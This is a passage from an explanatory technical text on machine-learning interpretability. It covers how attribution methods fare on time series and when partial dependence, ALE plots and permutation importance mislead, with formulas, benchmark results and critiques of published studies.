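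As with completeness, an exact sum does not guarantee that each contribution is right. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran a deletion test, removing concepts from most to least important. The class score and overall accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by the network's own contributions than when they used approximate measures. These included gradient-based saliency and Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept. In one layer, removing a few concepts greatly reduced accuracy because those concepts contributed to every decision. Ranking by the network's own contributions still worked better when the researchers kept those concepts in place.

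The test shows that common approximations can rank concepts poorly even when an exact breakdown exists. It doesn't measure their error on ordinary networks, which have no such breakdown to compare them with. FaCT also cannot explain a model already in use, because it is not a post-hoc method. The concepts its network learns have no names, so people or labelling software have to decide what each one represents.

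### Time series and tables

All the experiments described here used images, so they don't show how often concept-based attribution fails on other data. Kim and colleagues left audio, video and other sequences to future work, but in principle TCAV needs only example inputs and a network with internal activations. A cardiologist could collect electrocardiograms with an irregular rhythm and test whether a network uses "irregular rhythm", which no single time step represents. The cardiologist would need to run the same checks and be especially careful about position, because a CAV trained on recordings with the irregular beats near the start might represent only early irregular beats.

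For tables, the method adds less when the columns are already named concepts, such as income or age. It could still help with concepts that involve several columns, such as "financially stable", if the model is a neural network. A model made of decision trees has no layers of activations in which to find a CAV.

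## Why do methods built for images do worse on time series?

Attribution methods do worse on time series mainly because they score each variable at each time step separately, while the evidence often lies in a pattern that spans many steps. When a series has several variables, the methods also tend to identify the right time but not the right variable. But some of the poor results may come from the tests, because different tests often give conflicting ratings of the same scores.

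### What is different about a time series

Successive readings in a time series carry overlapping information. In an electrocardiogram (ECG) with 500 readings a second, the main spike of a heartbeat spans dozens of readings, and each is easy to guess from its neighbours. Deleting one reading therefore changes the output very little, even if the network relies entirely on the spike. Shapley values divide the credit among all the readings in the spike, so each gets a small score that is hard to distinguish from noise.

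The evidence may also be a change or a rhythm rather than the value at any one moment. Suppose a model subtracts the second of two readings from the first. For readings of 5 and 3, the output is 2, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives scores of 5 and −3. If both readings rise by 10, the output is still 2, but the scores become 15 and −13. The scores still add up to the output, but they don't show that only the difference matters.

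Finally, few people can tell a good map of a time series from a bad one, whereas anyone can see whether highlighted pixels form a dog. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) shows four maps of the same ECG for the same network, and they look very different. Because bad maps are hard to spot, much of the research uses synthetic series in which the evidence is known.

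### The right moment but the wrong variable

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built the first large benchmark of this kind, with 70 synthetic datasets that combine ten arrangements of the evidence with seven kinds of background noise. Each series has 50 variables and 50 time steps, or 2,500 features. In most datasets, the researchers marked the class by adding 1 to the features in a block for one class and subtracting 1 for the other. The block could stay in the middle, change position from one series to the next, or cover only a few variables or a few time steps.

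They trained recurrent networks, which read a series step by step, as well as temporal convolutional networks and transformers. They then compared ten attribution methods with random scores, using only networks that classified more than 95% of the series correctly. To delete a feature, they replaced it with a new value from the same background process, so the altered series still resembled the training data.

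The methods usually found the informative time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to nearly all the variables, including those that contained only noise. No method was clearly better than the others, and the type of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For one standard recurrent network, deleting the highest-scored features reduced accuracy about as much as deleting features at random. The methods that produced the steepest falls in accuracy mostly matched the known evidence worst, so a steep fall was not a reliable sign of a good map.

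Ismail and colleagues also treated each series as a 50 by 50 picture and trained an ordinary image network on it. The image network's maps highlighted the informative variables at the informative times, while the temporal network's maps highlighted whole time steps. The data and the saliency methods were the same, so the difference came from the network. When they rearranged the data into a single long variable, the temporal network's maps became clear too, but with two variables the maps were already harder to read.

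Ismail and colleagues call the exact cause an open question. One possible explanation is that each filter in a temporal network's first layer combines all 50 variables at once. If the upper layers respond strongly to a time step, every variable with a non-zero weight in those filters gets a large gradient, whether or not it carries a signal. An image network's filters cover only a few neighbouring variables, so they can keep the variables separate. The researchers do not recommend treating time series as images, because this often makes predictions worse.

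### Scoring times and variables separately

Since the methods were better at finding times than variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which scores the two separately. It starts with a map $R(X)$ from any attribution method, blanks one time step $t$ and computes the map again. The total change in the map is the score of that time step. The procedure does the same for each variable $i$, then multiplies the two scores:

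$$\Delta_t=\sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X)-R_{j,s}(X^{\setminus t})\big|,\qquad \Delta_i=\sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X)-R_{j,s}(X^{\setminus i})\big|,\qquad R^{\text{new}}_{i,t}=\Delta_i\,\Delta_t$$

Here $X^{\setminus t}$ is the series with time step $t$ set to zero, and $X^{\setminus i}$ is the series with variable $i$ set to zero. To save computing time, the procedure skips the second stage for time steps that score below a threshold and gives every variable at those steps a score of zero. A 50 by 50 series can still require 100 or more additional maps.

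The researchers scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks all the evidence above everything else. For gradient maps of the temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised this area from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block of evidence was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The rescaled maps scored higher than those from the other methods in the comparison, but still far below 1.

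The formula suits this benchmark particularly well. It gives each variable one score for the whole series, so the new map is always a grid of products, which can represent a rectangular block. If the evidence is instead in variable 1 at step 1 and in variable 2 at step 2, both variables and both steps get high scores, and the map highlights all four combinations, including two wrong ones. The procedure also measures changes in the map rather than in the output. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so rescaling its gradient map would give every feature a score of zero.

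### Training a network for the deletion test

Turbé and colleagues criticise the benchmark for assuming that a network uses all of the planted evidence and nothing else. They also point out that a network can solve the task by noticing a shift in the average, without learning how the series changes over time. They prefer a deletion test, which doesn't need that assumption. But deletion tests usually create inputs unlike the training data.

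They solve this by training the network on damaged series before the test. In each training batch, they replaced up to 80% of the time series with random noise, in blocks of one to seven steps. They used the same noise in the deletion test, so a fall in the network's confidence should mostly reflect lost information. Unlike retraining after removal, this tests the same network that the map explains. But the developer has to train the network this way from the start, so the test can't be applied to an existing model. The damage in training also only approximates the damage in the test, because a deletion test removes the readings with the highest scores, and these can form longer blocks than the random ones.

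The researchers compared six methods on three types of network and three datasets: synthetic series, engine recordings and ECGs. They plotted how far the network's confidence fell as they removed the highest-scored readings. The table gives the area under that curve, so higher is better. The last column is the average over all nine combinations of network and dataset.

| Method | ECG, recurrent | ECG, convolutional | ECG, transformer | Average of nine |
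|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 | 0.57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 | 0.51 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 | 0.48 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 | 0.40 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.22 |
| Random order | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 | 0.22 |

DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a baseline, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between baselines and noisy copies of the input. Shapley value sampling, which averages over random orders of revealing the features, was best or tied for best in eight of the nine combinations, but it was also the slowest. KernelSHAP was worse than random order in four of the nine, probably because it has to estimate a separate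 score for every reading from a limited number of samples.

Even the better methods were reliable only for ranking readings by importance. Turbé and colleagues compared the deleted readings' share of the positive attribution with the share of confidence the model lost, and the two did not match for any method. A reading with a score of 0.1 out of a total of 1 therefore doesn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction, although it probably matters more than one with a score of 0.05.

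*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) repeated the comparison on 20 public datasets and one synthetic one. KernelSHAP came last on all the public datasets, while DeepSHAP was best for convolutional networks and Shapley value sampling was best for the other two network types. But methods that did well on average still failed on some individual series. On the synthetic data, deleting the 15% of readings that DeepSHAP scored highest reduced the network's confidence by 66% on average. In two of the four series shown in the paper, however, the confidence barely changed, and the high scores were scattered over the whole series instead of clustering on the planted pattern. A small change can also mean that the network was very sure of its prediction, so it doesn't always indicate a bad map.

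### Different results for different classes

An average can also hide differences between classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, ran deletion tests on four public datasets and examined each class separately. They deleted readings once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and averaged the gap between the resulting probabilities:

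$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p^{\text{low}}_i-p^{\text{high}}_i\big)$$

Here $p^{\text{high}}_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after $i$ deletions, starting with the highest-scored readings, and $p^{\text{low}}_i$ is the same probability when the deletions start with the lowest-scored ones. The value is 1 at best, and around 0 if the order of deletion makes no difference.

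On recordings of engine noise, occlusion scored an average of 0.205 for InceptionTime, a network designed for time series, when zeros replaced the deleted readings. A version of the score that penalizes differences between classes was −0.001. With two classes of equal size, this version equals the score of the worse class, so the other class must have scored about 0.41. The test seemed to confirm the explanations for one class and show no effect for the other.

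Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to associate the replacement values with one of the classes. If a network associates a flat line with class 0, replacing readings with zeros will not reduce its confidence in class 0, however accurate the attribution scores are. This fits Picard and colleagues' finding that image networks confidently assign a class to pictures containing only replacement values. But the attribution scores could also be less accurate for one class.

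To separate the two explanations, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, created eight synthetic datasets. Each series had 150 steps of noise with one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. The classes differed in either the strength of the pattern (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps). The researchers trained two networks on each dataset, computed attributions using gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and compared the deletion score with how well the attributions matched the pattern's location.

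In seven of the eight datasets, the attributions matched the known location of the pattern better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern. But in six of the eight, the deletion test gave better scores to the other class. For one network and waves of different strengths, occlusion scored 0.68 for locating the strong wave and 0.31 for the weak one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With zeros as the replacement, its deletion score was 0.23 for the strong wave and 0.56 for the weak one. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

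That result is odd, because deleting part of a strong wave should make it look weak, but deleting part of a weak wave should not make it look strong. The result suggests that the networks were reacting to more than the loss of evidence. Baer and colleagues conclude that a good deletion score doesn't show that an attribution identifies the features that distinguish the classes.

The known evidence isn't a perfect standard either. To recognise a raised level, a network may need only the points where the level changes, and a faithful map would then miss most of the marked window. A network can also use accidental differences between the classes. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), which presents software that generates such datasets and records where the evidence is, describes this risk. The wave datasets may contain such a difference. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the wave covered 60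 of the 150 steps. If the researchers standardised each series separately, the noise outside the wave would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 in the class with the strong wave and 0.91 in the other. A network could use this difference, and a map that highlighted the noise would then be faithful but count as wrong.

### Two models with identical forecasts

A stronger criticism is that attribution methods are unsuitable for time series in principle. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues this with two forecasting models that agree on all real data. Suppose the second of two readings is always exactly half the first, so $x_2=0.5\,x_1$. Two models forecast the next reading:

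$$f_A=x_2,\qquad f_B=x_2+0.5\,(x_2-0.5\,x_1)$$

The term in brackets is zero for every real series, so models A and B make the same forecast on any real series. For the readings 4 and 2, both forecast 2. But Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives these readings scores of 0 and 2 for model A, and −1 and 3 for model B. The first reading therefore seems to have no effect on model A's forecast but to lower model B's.

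The paper proposes a criterion called DAG-faithfulness, named after the directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows without loops. The graph has an arrow from a reading to the forecast if the forecast still depends on that reading once all the other readings are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if it implies the same dependencies as this graph. The criterion therefore requires that models that agree on all real data get the same scores, and that a reading that adds nothing to the others get a score of zero.

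The researchers tested 11 methods on models A and B and on a third model, $f_C=x_2+\gamma x_1$, which uses both readings. For models A and C, the second reading also contained noise, so the first did not fully determine it. The table shows the average size of the score for the first reading.

| Method | Model A | Model C | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the criterion | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
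| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT; WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

ShapTime adapts Shapley values to time series. FIT and WinIT replace a reading with a plausible value from a generative model, and Dynamask searches for a small set of readings that matter while replacing the others with smoothed values. The paper describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the most promising, but FIT and WinIT missed the first reading's real effect in model C, and Dynamask barely detected it. A method that always returned zero would also pass for models A and B.

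The example shows that gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can depend on how a model treats series that never occur. This also happens when two columns in a table are closely related, but it is probably common in time series because neighbouring readings are so similar.

The paper doesn't prove its general claim that no existing method that gives each reading a single score can meet both requirements. Part of the proof shows that a score measuring how far the average forecast shifts when only one reading is known can be the same for models A and C, but only for one particular value of $\gamma$. The paper's theorem on SHAP relies on an argument that SHAP must give the first reading of model A a non-zero score. This holds for the conditional version of SHAP, which gives the first reading a non-zero score because it helps to predict the second, but not for KernelSHAP, which gives it zero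 in the paper's own experiment.

The criterion also has a problem in the case meant to support it. If each reading determines the other, a model computing $0.5\,x_1$ agrees with model A on all real data too. The two models must then get the same scores, although one uses only the first reading and the other only the second. By the paper's definition, neither reading has an arrow to the forecast, because each adds nothing once the other is known. A DAG-faithful method would therefore give both readings a score of zero and leave the forecast unexplained.

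Whether the scores for model B are wrong depends on the question being asked, as does the choice between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data. An engineer who wants to know how a faulty first reading would affect the forecast needs to know that model B reacts to that reading and model A does not. Someone who only wants to know how the forecasts relate to real series doesn't need to distinguish between the models.

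### Scores for frequencies and other components

Another option is to keep the method and change the features it scores. The readings 5 and 3, for example, can be expressed as their mean, 4, and half their difference, 1. The model that subtracts one reading from the other then equals twice the half-difference, so Integrated Gradients gives the mean a score of 0 and the half-difference a score of 2. These scores stay the same if both readings rise by 10.

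Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, generalise this idea. Let $T$ be a reversible transformation that turns the series $x$ into components $z=T(x)$, such as the strengths of different frequencies. The network still receives an ordinary series, but the path of Integrated Gradients now runs through the components:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z)=(z_i-z'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(T^{-1}(z'+\alpha(z-z'))\big)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

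The Fourier transform splits a series into waves of different frequencies and describes each wave by a complex number. Kechris and colleagues extend the formula to complex numbers, and the scores still satisfy completeness.

The first test used a small network built by hand to distinguish waves of about 1 cycle per second from waves of about 4. One of its filters passes only slow waves and the other only fast ones. The ordinary map highlighted points at regular intervals along the wave, which does not reveal how the network works. The frequency map had a single peak, at 1 cycle per second for the slow wave and at 4 for the fast one.

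Their main example with real data is a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. The sensor also picks up interference, for instance from movement. In one recording the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, and the frequency map highlighted the heart rate and twice the heart rate, where the heart's signal should be. In another the estimate was off by 27 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Such a map can therefore show a user that an estimate is based on interference, if the user roughly knows the true heart rate.

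| Test | Top 3% of frequency components | Top 3% of time points |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the estimate after deleting them | 66.39 beats per minute | 10.13 beats per minute |
| Change in the estimate when only they remain | 37.98 beats per minute | 94.58 beats per minute |

Frequencies did better in both tests, but the tests didn't compare equal amounts of signal. A clean pulse signal consists mainly of two frequencies, so 3% of the frequency components can contain most of it, whereas removing 3% of the time points leaves the rhythm visible. The figures show that frequencies are a better unit for explaining this network, but not that their scores are more accurate. When only the top 3% of frequencies were kept, the estimate was still 38 beats away from the original, a large error for a heart rate.

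In a test on brain recordings, researchers split the signal into statistically independent sources and scored each source's importance to a network that detects epileptic seizures. Keeping only the highest-scored source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, while keeping only a random source changed it by 0.44. Deleting the highest-scored source changed it by 0.18, and deleting a random one by 0.01.

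The user has to choose the transformation, and the best choice varied between datasets in the researchers' benchmarks. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a clean-looking but misleading map. For example, if a network detects one short spike, a frequency map spreads the evidence over many frequencies, because a spike contains nearly all of them.

### Scores for named regions

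Cardiologists divide a heartbeat into named regions, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the main chambers contract. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores these regions instead of single readings. It describes each region by a few features, such as its level and the height of its peak, and computes a form of Shapley value that keeps a region's features together. To remove a region, it uses a statistical model to generate a plausible replacement instead of inserting a flat line.

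Two tests compared GRAIL with twelve other methods or variants on six datasets. Both correlate the importance a method assigns to each region with the change in output when that region is removed. One test replaces regions with the same kind of generated values that GRAIL uses, and the other splices in simpler values that do not have to look realistic. The table gives the results for three of the methods.

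| Method | Synthetic, generated | Synthetic, spliced | ECG, generated | ECG, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |

On the synthetic data, the choice of replacement reverses the ranking. Each method does well when the test removes evidence in roughly the way the method itself does, and has a negative correlation otherwise. Menadjiev and colleagues report both tests for this reason. On the ECGs, all three methods have positive correlations in both tests, which is more encouraging. Under the other methods' kind of removal, GRAIL scores 0.374 on the ECGs and several methods beat it, the best with 0.517, so the researchers go too far when they say GRAIL also wins on real data in that test.

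The generated replacements aren't necessarily realistic either. When the generator's predictions were checked against real readings, its uncertainty estimates were poor, especially on the datasets where GRAIL did best. A high score in the first test may therefore partly reflect agreement between the method and its own generator.

KernelSHAP was close to random in the tests by Turbé and colleagues, but it was the best of the other methods on the ECGs with generated replacements. There it had to score a few regions instead of hundreds of readings. This supports the suspicion that the number of features was its main problem, although the datasets and tests also differ.

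Scoring regions of the signal also lets us compare them with other information about the patient. Menadjiev and colleagues explained a network that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from an ECG, age and sex. For 62.5% of the patients, age had a larger score than sex or any region of the heartbeat. A map of the ECG alone could not have shown this, and a hospital might want to know it before using the network. The researchers have not yet tested whether such explanations help doctors.

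## When does a partial dependence plot mislead?

A partial dependence plot (PDP) misleads most often in two situations. If a feature raises the prediction for some records and lowers it for others, the effects can cancel and leave a flat curve. If features are correlated, the curve includes predictions for records that could not exist, and even an accurate model's predictions for those records can be erratic. A PDP can also be imprecise if it rests on too few records. Developers can manipulate it, and readers often mistake it for evidence about causes.

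### How to draw the curves

Jerome Friedman introduced the PDP in 2001. To draw one for feature $j$, software chooses a series of values for that feature. It enters the first value in every record, runs the model on all the altered records and averages the predictions. Then it does the same for the other values and joins the averages with a line. With $n$ records, and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ for the other features of record $i$, the height of the curve at value $v$ is

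$$\text{PDP}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f\big(v,\,x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve $f(v,x^{(i)}_{-j})$ for each record, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The PDP is the average of these curves.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots come from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, which appeared in a journal in 2020 with Jingyu Zhu as co-author. Software divides the feature's range into $K$ intervals that contain about equally many records. For each record, it sets the feature to the upper and then the lower end of the interval that the record falls in, leaves the other features alone, and takes the difference between the two predictions. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up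 the averages from left to right:

$$\text{ALE}_j(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x^{(i)}_j\in(z_{k-1},\,z_k]}\Big[f\big(z_k,x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)-f\big(z_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)\Big]-c$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of records in it, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$. The constant $c$ shifts the curve so that its average over the records is zero. ALE plots also need fewer predictions than PDPs: with 1,000 records and 50 values, 2,000 instead of 50,000.

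All three kinds of curve are least reliable where there are few records. In an example from *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a model predicts daily bicycle rentals. Predicted rentals fall as the wind gets stronger but stay level between 25 and 35 km/h. Cyclists probably do mind such winds, but the data had too few windy days for the model to learn this. Marking the records along the horizontal axis lets the reader see where they are sparse.

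### Effects that cancel

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 records in which the effect of one feature depends on another:

$$y=0.2\,x_1-5\,x_2+10\,x_2\,\mathbf{1}[x_3\ge 0]+\text{noise}$$

All three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. When $x_3$ is negative, $y$ falls by 5 for each unit of $x_2$, and otherwise it rises by 5. At $x_2=0.8$, the feature therefore contributes −4 in about half of the records and +4 in the rest. A model made of many decision trees, trained on these data, produced a nearly flat PDP for $x_2$, as if the feature had no effect, while the ICE curves formed a clear cross of rising and falling lines. Some software ranks features by how much their PDPs vary, which would put $x_2$ near the bottom.

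An ALE plot would not help here. Within each interval of $x_2$, about half the differences are positive and half are negative, so their average is close to zero too.

ICE curves that start at very different heights can be hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to start at the same point, or plot their slopes. In a model that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods, the PDP for the age of the houses declined only slightly, but the shifted curves spread out in both directions, with differences of up to about 14% of the whole range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested that home size explained the spread, as greater age went with a higher predicted price in neighbourhoods with larger homes and a lower one in those with smaller homes.

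ICE curves show that effects differ but not which feature is responsible. Regional plots can show which one by dividing the records into groups with similar curves and drawing a PDP for each group. In the example with three features, splitting the records at $x_3=0$ gives one line with a slope of −5 and another with a slope of 5. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* splits the records by species by hand for a model that predicts whether a penguin is female. A higher weight lowers the predicted probability for Adelie penguins but hardly affects it for Chinstraps, which the plot for all species together does not show. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends drawing ICE curves along with every PDP or splitting the PDP by a second feature. Drawing the ICE curves takes almost no extra computation, since the software has to compute them to draw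 the PDP.

### Records that could not exist

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose two features are equal in every record, $x_1=x_2$, and spread evenly between 0 and 1. They might be the same temperature from two sensors. A model computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+8\max\big(0,\;|x_1-x_2|-0.3\big)$$

The second term is zero unless the features differ by more than 0.3, which never happens in the data, so the output is $x_1$ for every real record.

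To compute the PDP at $x_1=0$, software sets $x_1$ to 0 in every record and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. In 70% of the altered records, $x_2$ is above the limit of 0.3. The average excess in those records is 0.35, so the PDP is $8\times0.7\times0.35=1.96$ instead of 0.

| Value of $x_1$ | Output for real records | PDP | ALE, shifted to start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
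| 1 | 1 | 2.96 | 1 |

The PDP falls until $x_1$ is about 0.44 and then rises steeply, although the output for real records rises steadily from 0 to 1. The PDP pairs each value of $x_1$ with every record's $x_2$, and in nearly half of these pairs the two values differ by more than 0.3, so the curve mostly reflects a term that never affects a real prediction. The ALE plot has the correct slope of 1 because ALE changes $x_1$ only within a narrow interval around its real value, so the difference between the features never reaches 0.3.

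Training can produce a similar model. The data contain no information about what the output should be when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are very different, so training determines it more or less by accident. Predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data is called extrapolation.

Apley generated 200 records in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ were nearly equal and the outcome was $x_1+x_2^2$, then trained a decision tree with 100 end points. The PDP was much too high for small values of $x_1$ because it used the tree's predictions for records with a small $x_1$ and a large $x_2$, a combination absent from the data. In a second test, Apley added noise to the outcome and trained 50 small neural networks, each on a new sample. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their ALE plots were always close to the true curves, but many of their PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful, so a model's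 high accuracy on real data is no reason to trust its PDP.

### Where ALE plots fail too

ALE plots reduce extrapolation but do not eliminate it. Take the two equal features again, with the model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=6x_1-5x_2$$

For real records, this also equals $x_1$. But if $x_1$ rises by 0.01 and $x_2$ stays the same, the output rises by 0.06. The PDP and the ALE plot therefore both have a slope of 6. Narrower intervals do not help, because any change to one feature alone produces a record in which the features differ.

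Many models are equivalent on these data. A common training penalty on large weights would favour $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$, for which both plots have a slope of 0.5. The slope then depends on the training procedure, not on the data. When the features are only nearly equal, as in Apley's tests, the model can learn something about their separate effects from the small differences between them, and an ALE plot can show what it has learned.

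An M-plot instead averages the predictions for real records with a similar $x_1$. Its slope is the expected 1 for all these models, but it would also be 1 for a model that returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, because an M-plot mixes the effects of correlated features. The differences in an ALE plot cancel whatever the other features contribute on their own.

When features are correlated and interact, it may be unclear which curve is right. Apley considers $f=x_1x_2$, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The PDP for $x_1$ is flat because the average of $x_2$ is zero. The ALE plot is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2-1)$, because records with a large $x_1$ tend to have a large $x_2$, and raising $x_1$ then raises the output. Apley sees arguments for both curves and advises against interpreting either without a plot of the two features together.

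### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance makes the model extrapolate for the same reason. To compute it, software shuffles one column, so that each record gets another record's value, and measures how much the model's error increases. If one column contains sex and another pregnancy, shuffling either column produces records of pregnant men.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested this on data with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

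$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\text{noise}$$

The researchers trained random forests, which average many decision trees, as well as neural networks and linear models, on samples of 2,000 records. When all features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the random forests and neural networks ranked these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. In a variant of the test, more data removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

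The linear models kept the correct order. Shuffling $x_j$ in a linear model changes the prediction by the coefficient $\beta_j$ times the change in $x_j$, whatever the values of the other features. The expected increase in squared error is

$$2\,\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

A feature that is uniform between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of 0.17 and a coefficient of 1.5 gives 0.38. Correlation does not appear in the formula, nor does it affect the PDP of a linear model, which is a straight line with slope $\beta_j$. But this shows only that both methods report the fitted coefficients correctly. The coefficients themselves can be arbitrary if two features are almost identical, as in the model $6x_1-5x_2$. The true relationship here was also linear, so the linear models predicted correctly even for impossible records.

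To see what goes wrong in the other models, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler problem in which only $x_1$ affects the outcome and $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$. A decision tree divides the data into rectangles and predicts the average outcome in each. No records combine a large $x_1$ with a small $x_2$, so the rectangle covering that corner must extend into a region with data. In some trees, the rectangle contains records in which both features are large, and in others, records in which both are small. The forest averages these trees, so its predictions in empty corners like this one also depend on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many records into those corners, which makes the irrelevant feature appear important. Neural networks' predictions for the corners instead varied widely from one trained network to the next.

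ICE curves showed the same errors, following the true relationship fairly well where the data supported them but often departing from it elsewhere. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible given the record's other features. Averaging only the solid parts would be a mistake, because the average at each value would then come from a different set of records, and the effect of $x_2$ would show up in the curve for $x_1$.

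Shuffling a feature can mislead even for a linear regression if the model includes products of features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted one to the Boston house prices. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the same average price for every neighbourhood would give a squared error of only about 84, so the model's predictions for the shuffled records must have been absurd. The researchers then shuffled only the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. The feature's importance fell from about 220 to 0.72, and it went from the most important feature to a minor one. Their random forest on the same data was much less affected.

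### What a correlated feature should score

Conditional permutation avoids impossible records by replacing a feature only with values that fit the rest of the record. Another way is to remove the feature, train a new model and measure how much worse it performs. In Hooker and Mentch's tests, these and two related methods agreed on the ranking of the features.

They also gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower scores when the two were correlated. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, the correct conditional importance of $x_1$ in this problem is 0.167 without correlation and 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9, although its coefficient is 1 in both cases. The importance falls because knowing $x_2$ makes $x_1$ largely redundant when they are strongly correlated. In real data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it and low when they also retrained the model. The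 ranks probably differ because the dataset also has a column for how warm it feels.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider such low scores as misleading as the inflated ones. If two important features are nearly identical, both get a conditional importance near zero, and an analyst might discard both. Zhu and Apley instead build curves from the model's local changes along paths through the data and score a feature by how much those curves vary. In a linear model, this score depends only on the feature's own coefficient and spread. In their tests, the score agreed with ordinary permutation importance when the model extrapolated well and was more reliable when the model extrapolated badly.

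Borgonovo and colleagues also built two scores from ALE plots, and one of them was far from the correct values. They attribute this to extrapolation, but a simpler explanation may be that the score depends on the number of intervals. It averages the squared change over a single interval, so doubling the number of intervals makes it about four times smaller for a linear model.

Which score is better depends on its purpose, as does the choice between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data. To decide whether to stop collecting a measurement, an analyst can retrain the model without it. Finding out how strongly the model reacts to that measurement requires a score that does not fall just because another feature carries the same information.

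### How much data the curves need

A PDP is an estimate, and it would change somewhat with different data. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare the curve an analyst draws with the curve for the true relationship. They split the expected squared error into four components:

$$\text{error}=(\text{model bias}+\text{estimation bias})^2+\text{model variance}+\text{estimation variance}$$

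Model bias is the error that remains after averaging the curves of models trained on many different samples. Model variance is how much the curve changes from one trained model to another. Two more errors come from drawing the curve. Estimation variance is how much the curve changes when it is drawn from different records, and estimation bias is any systematic error that drawing it adds.

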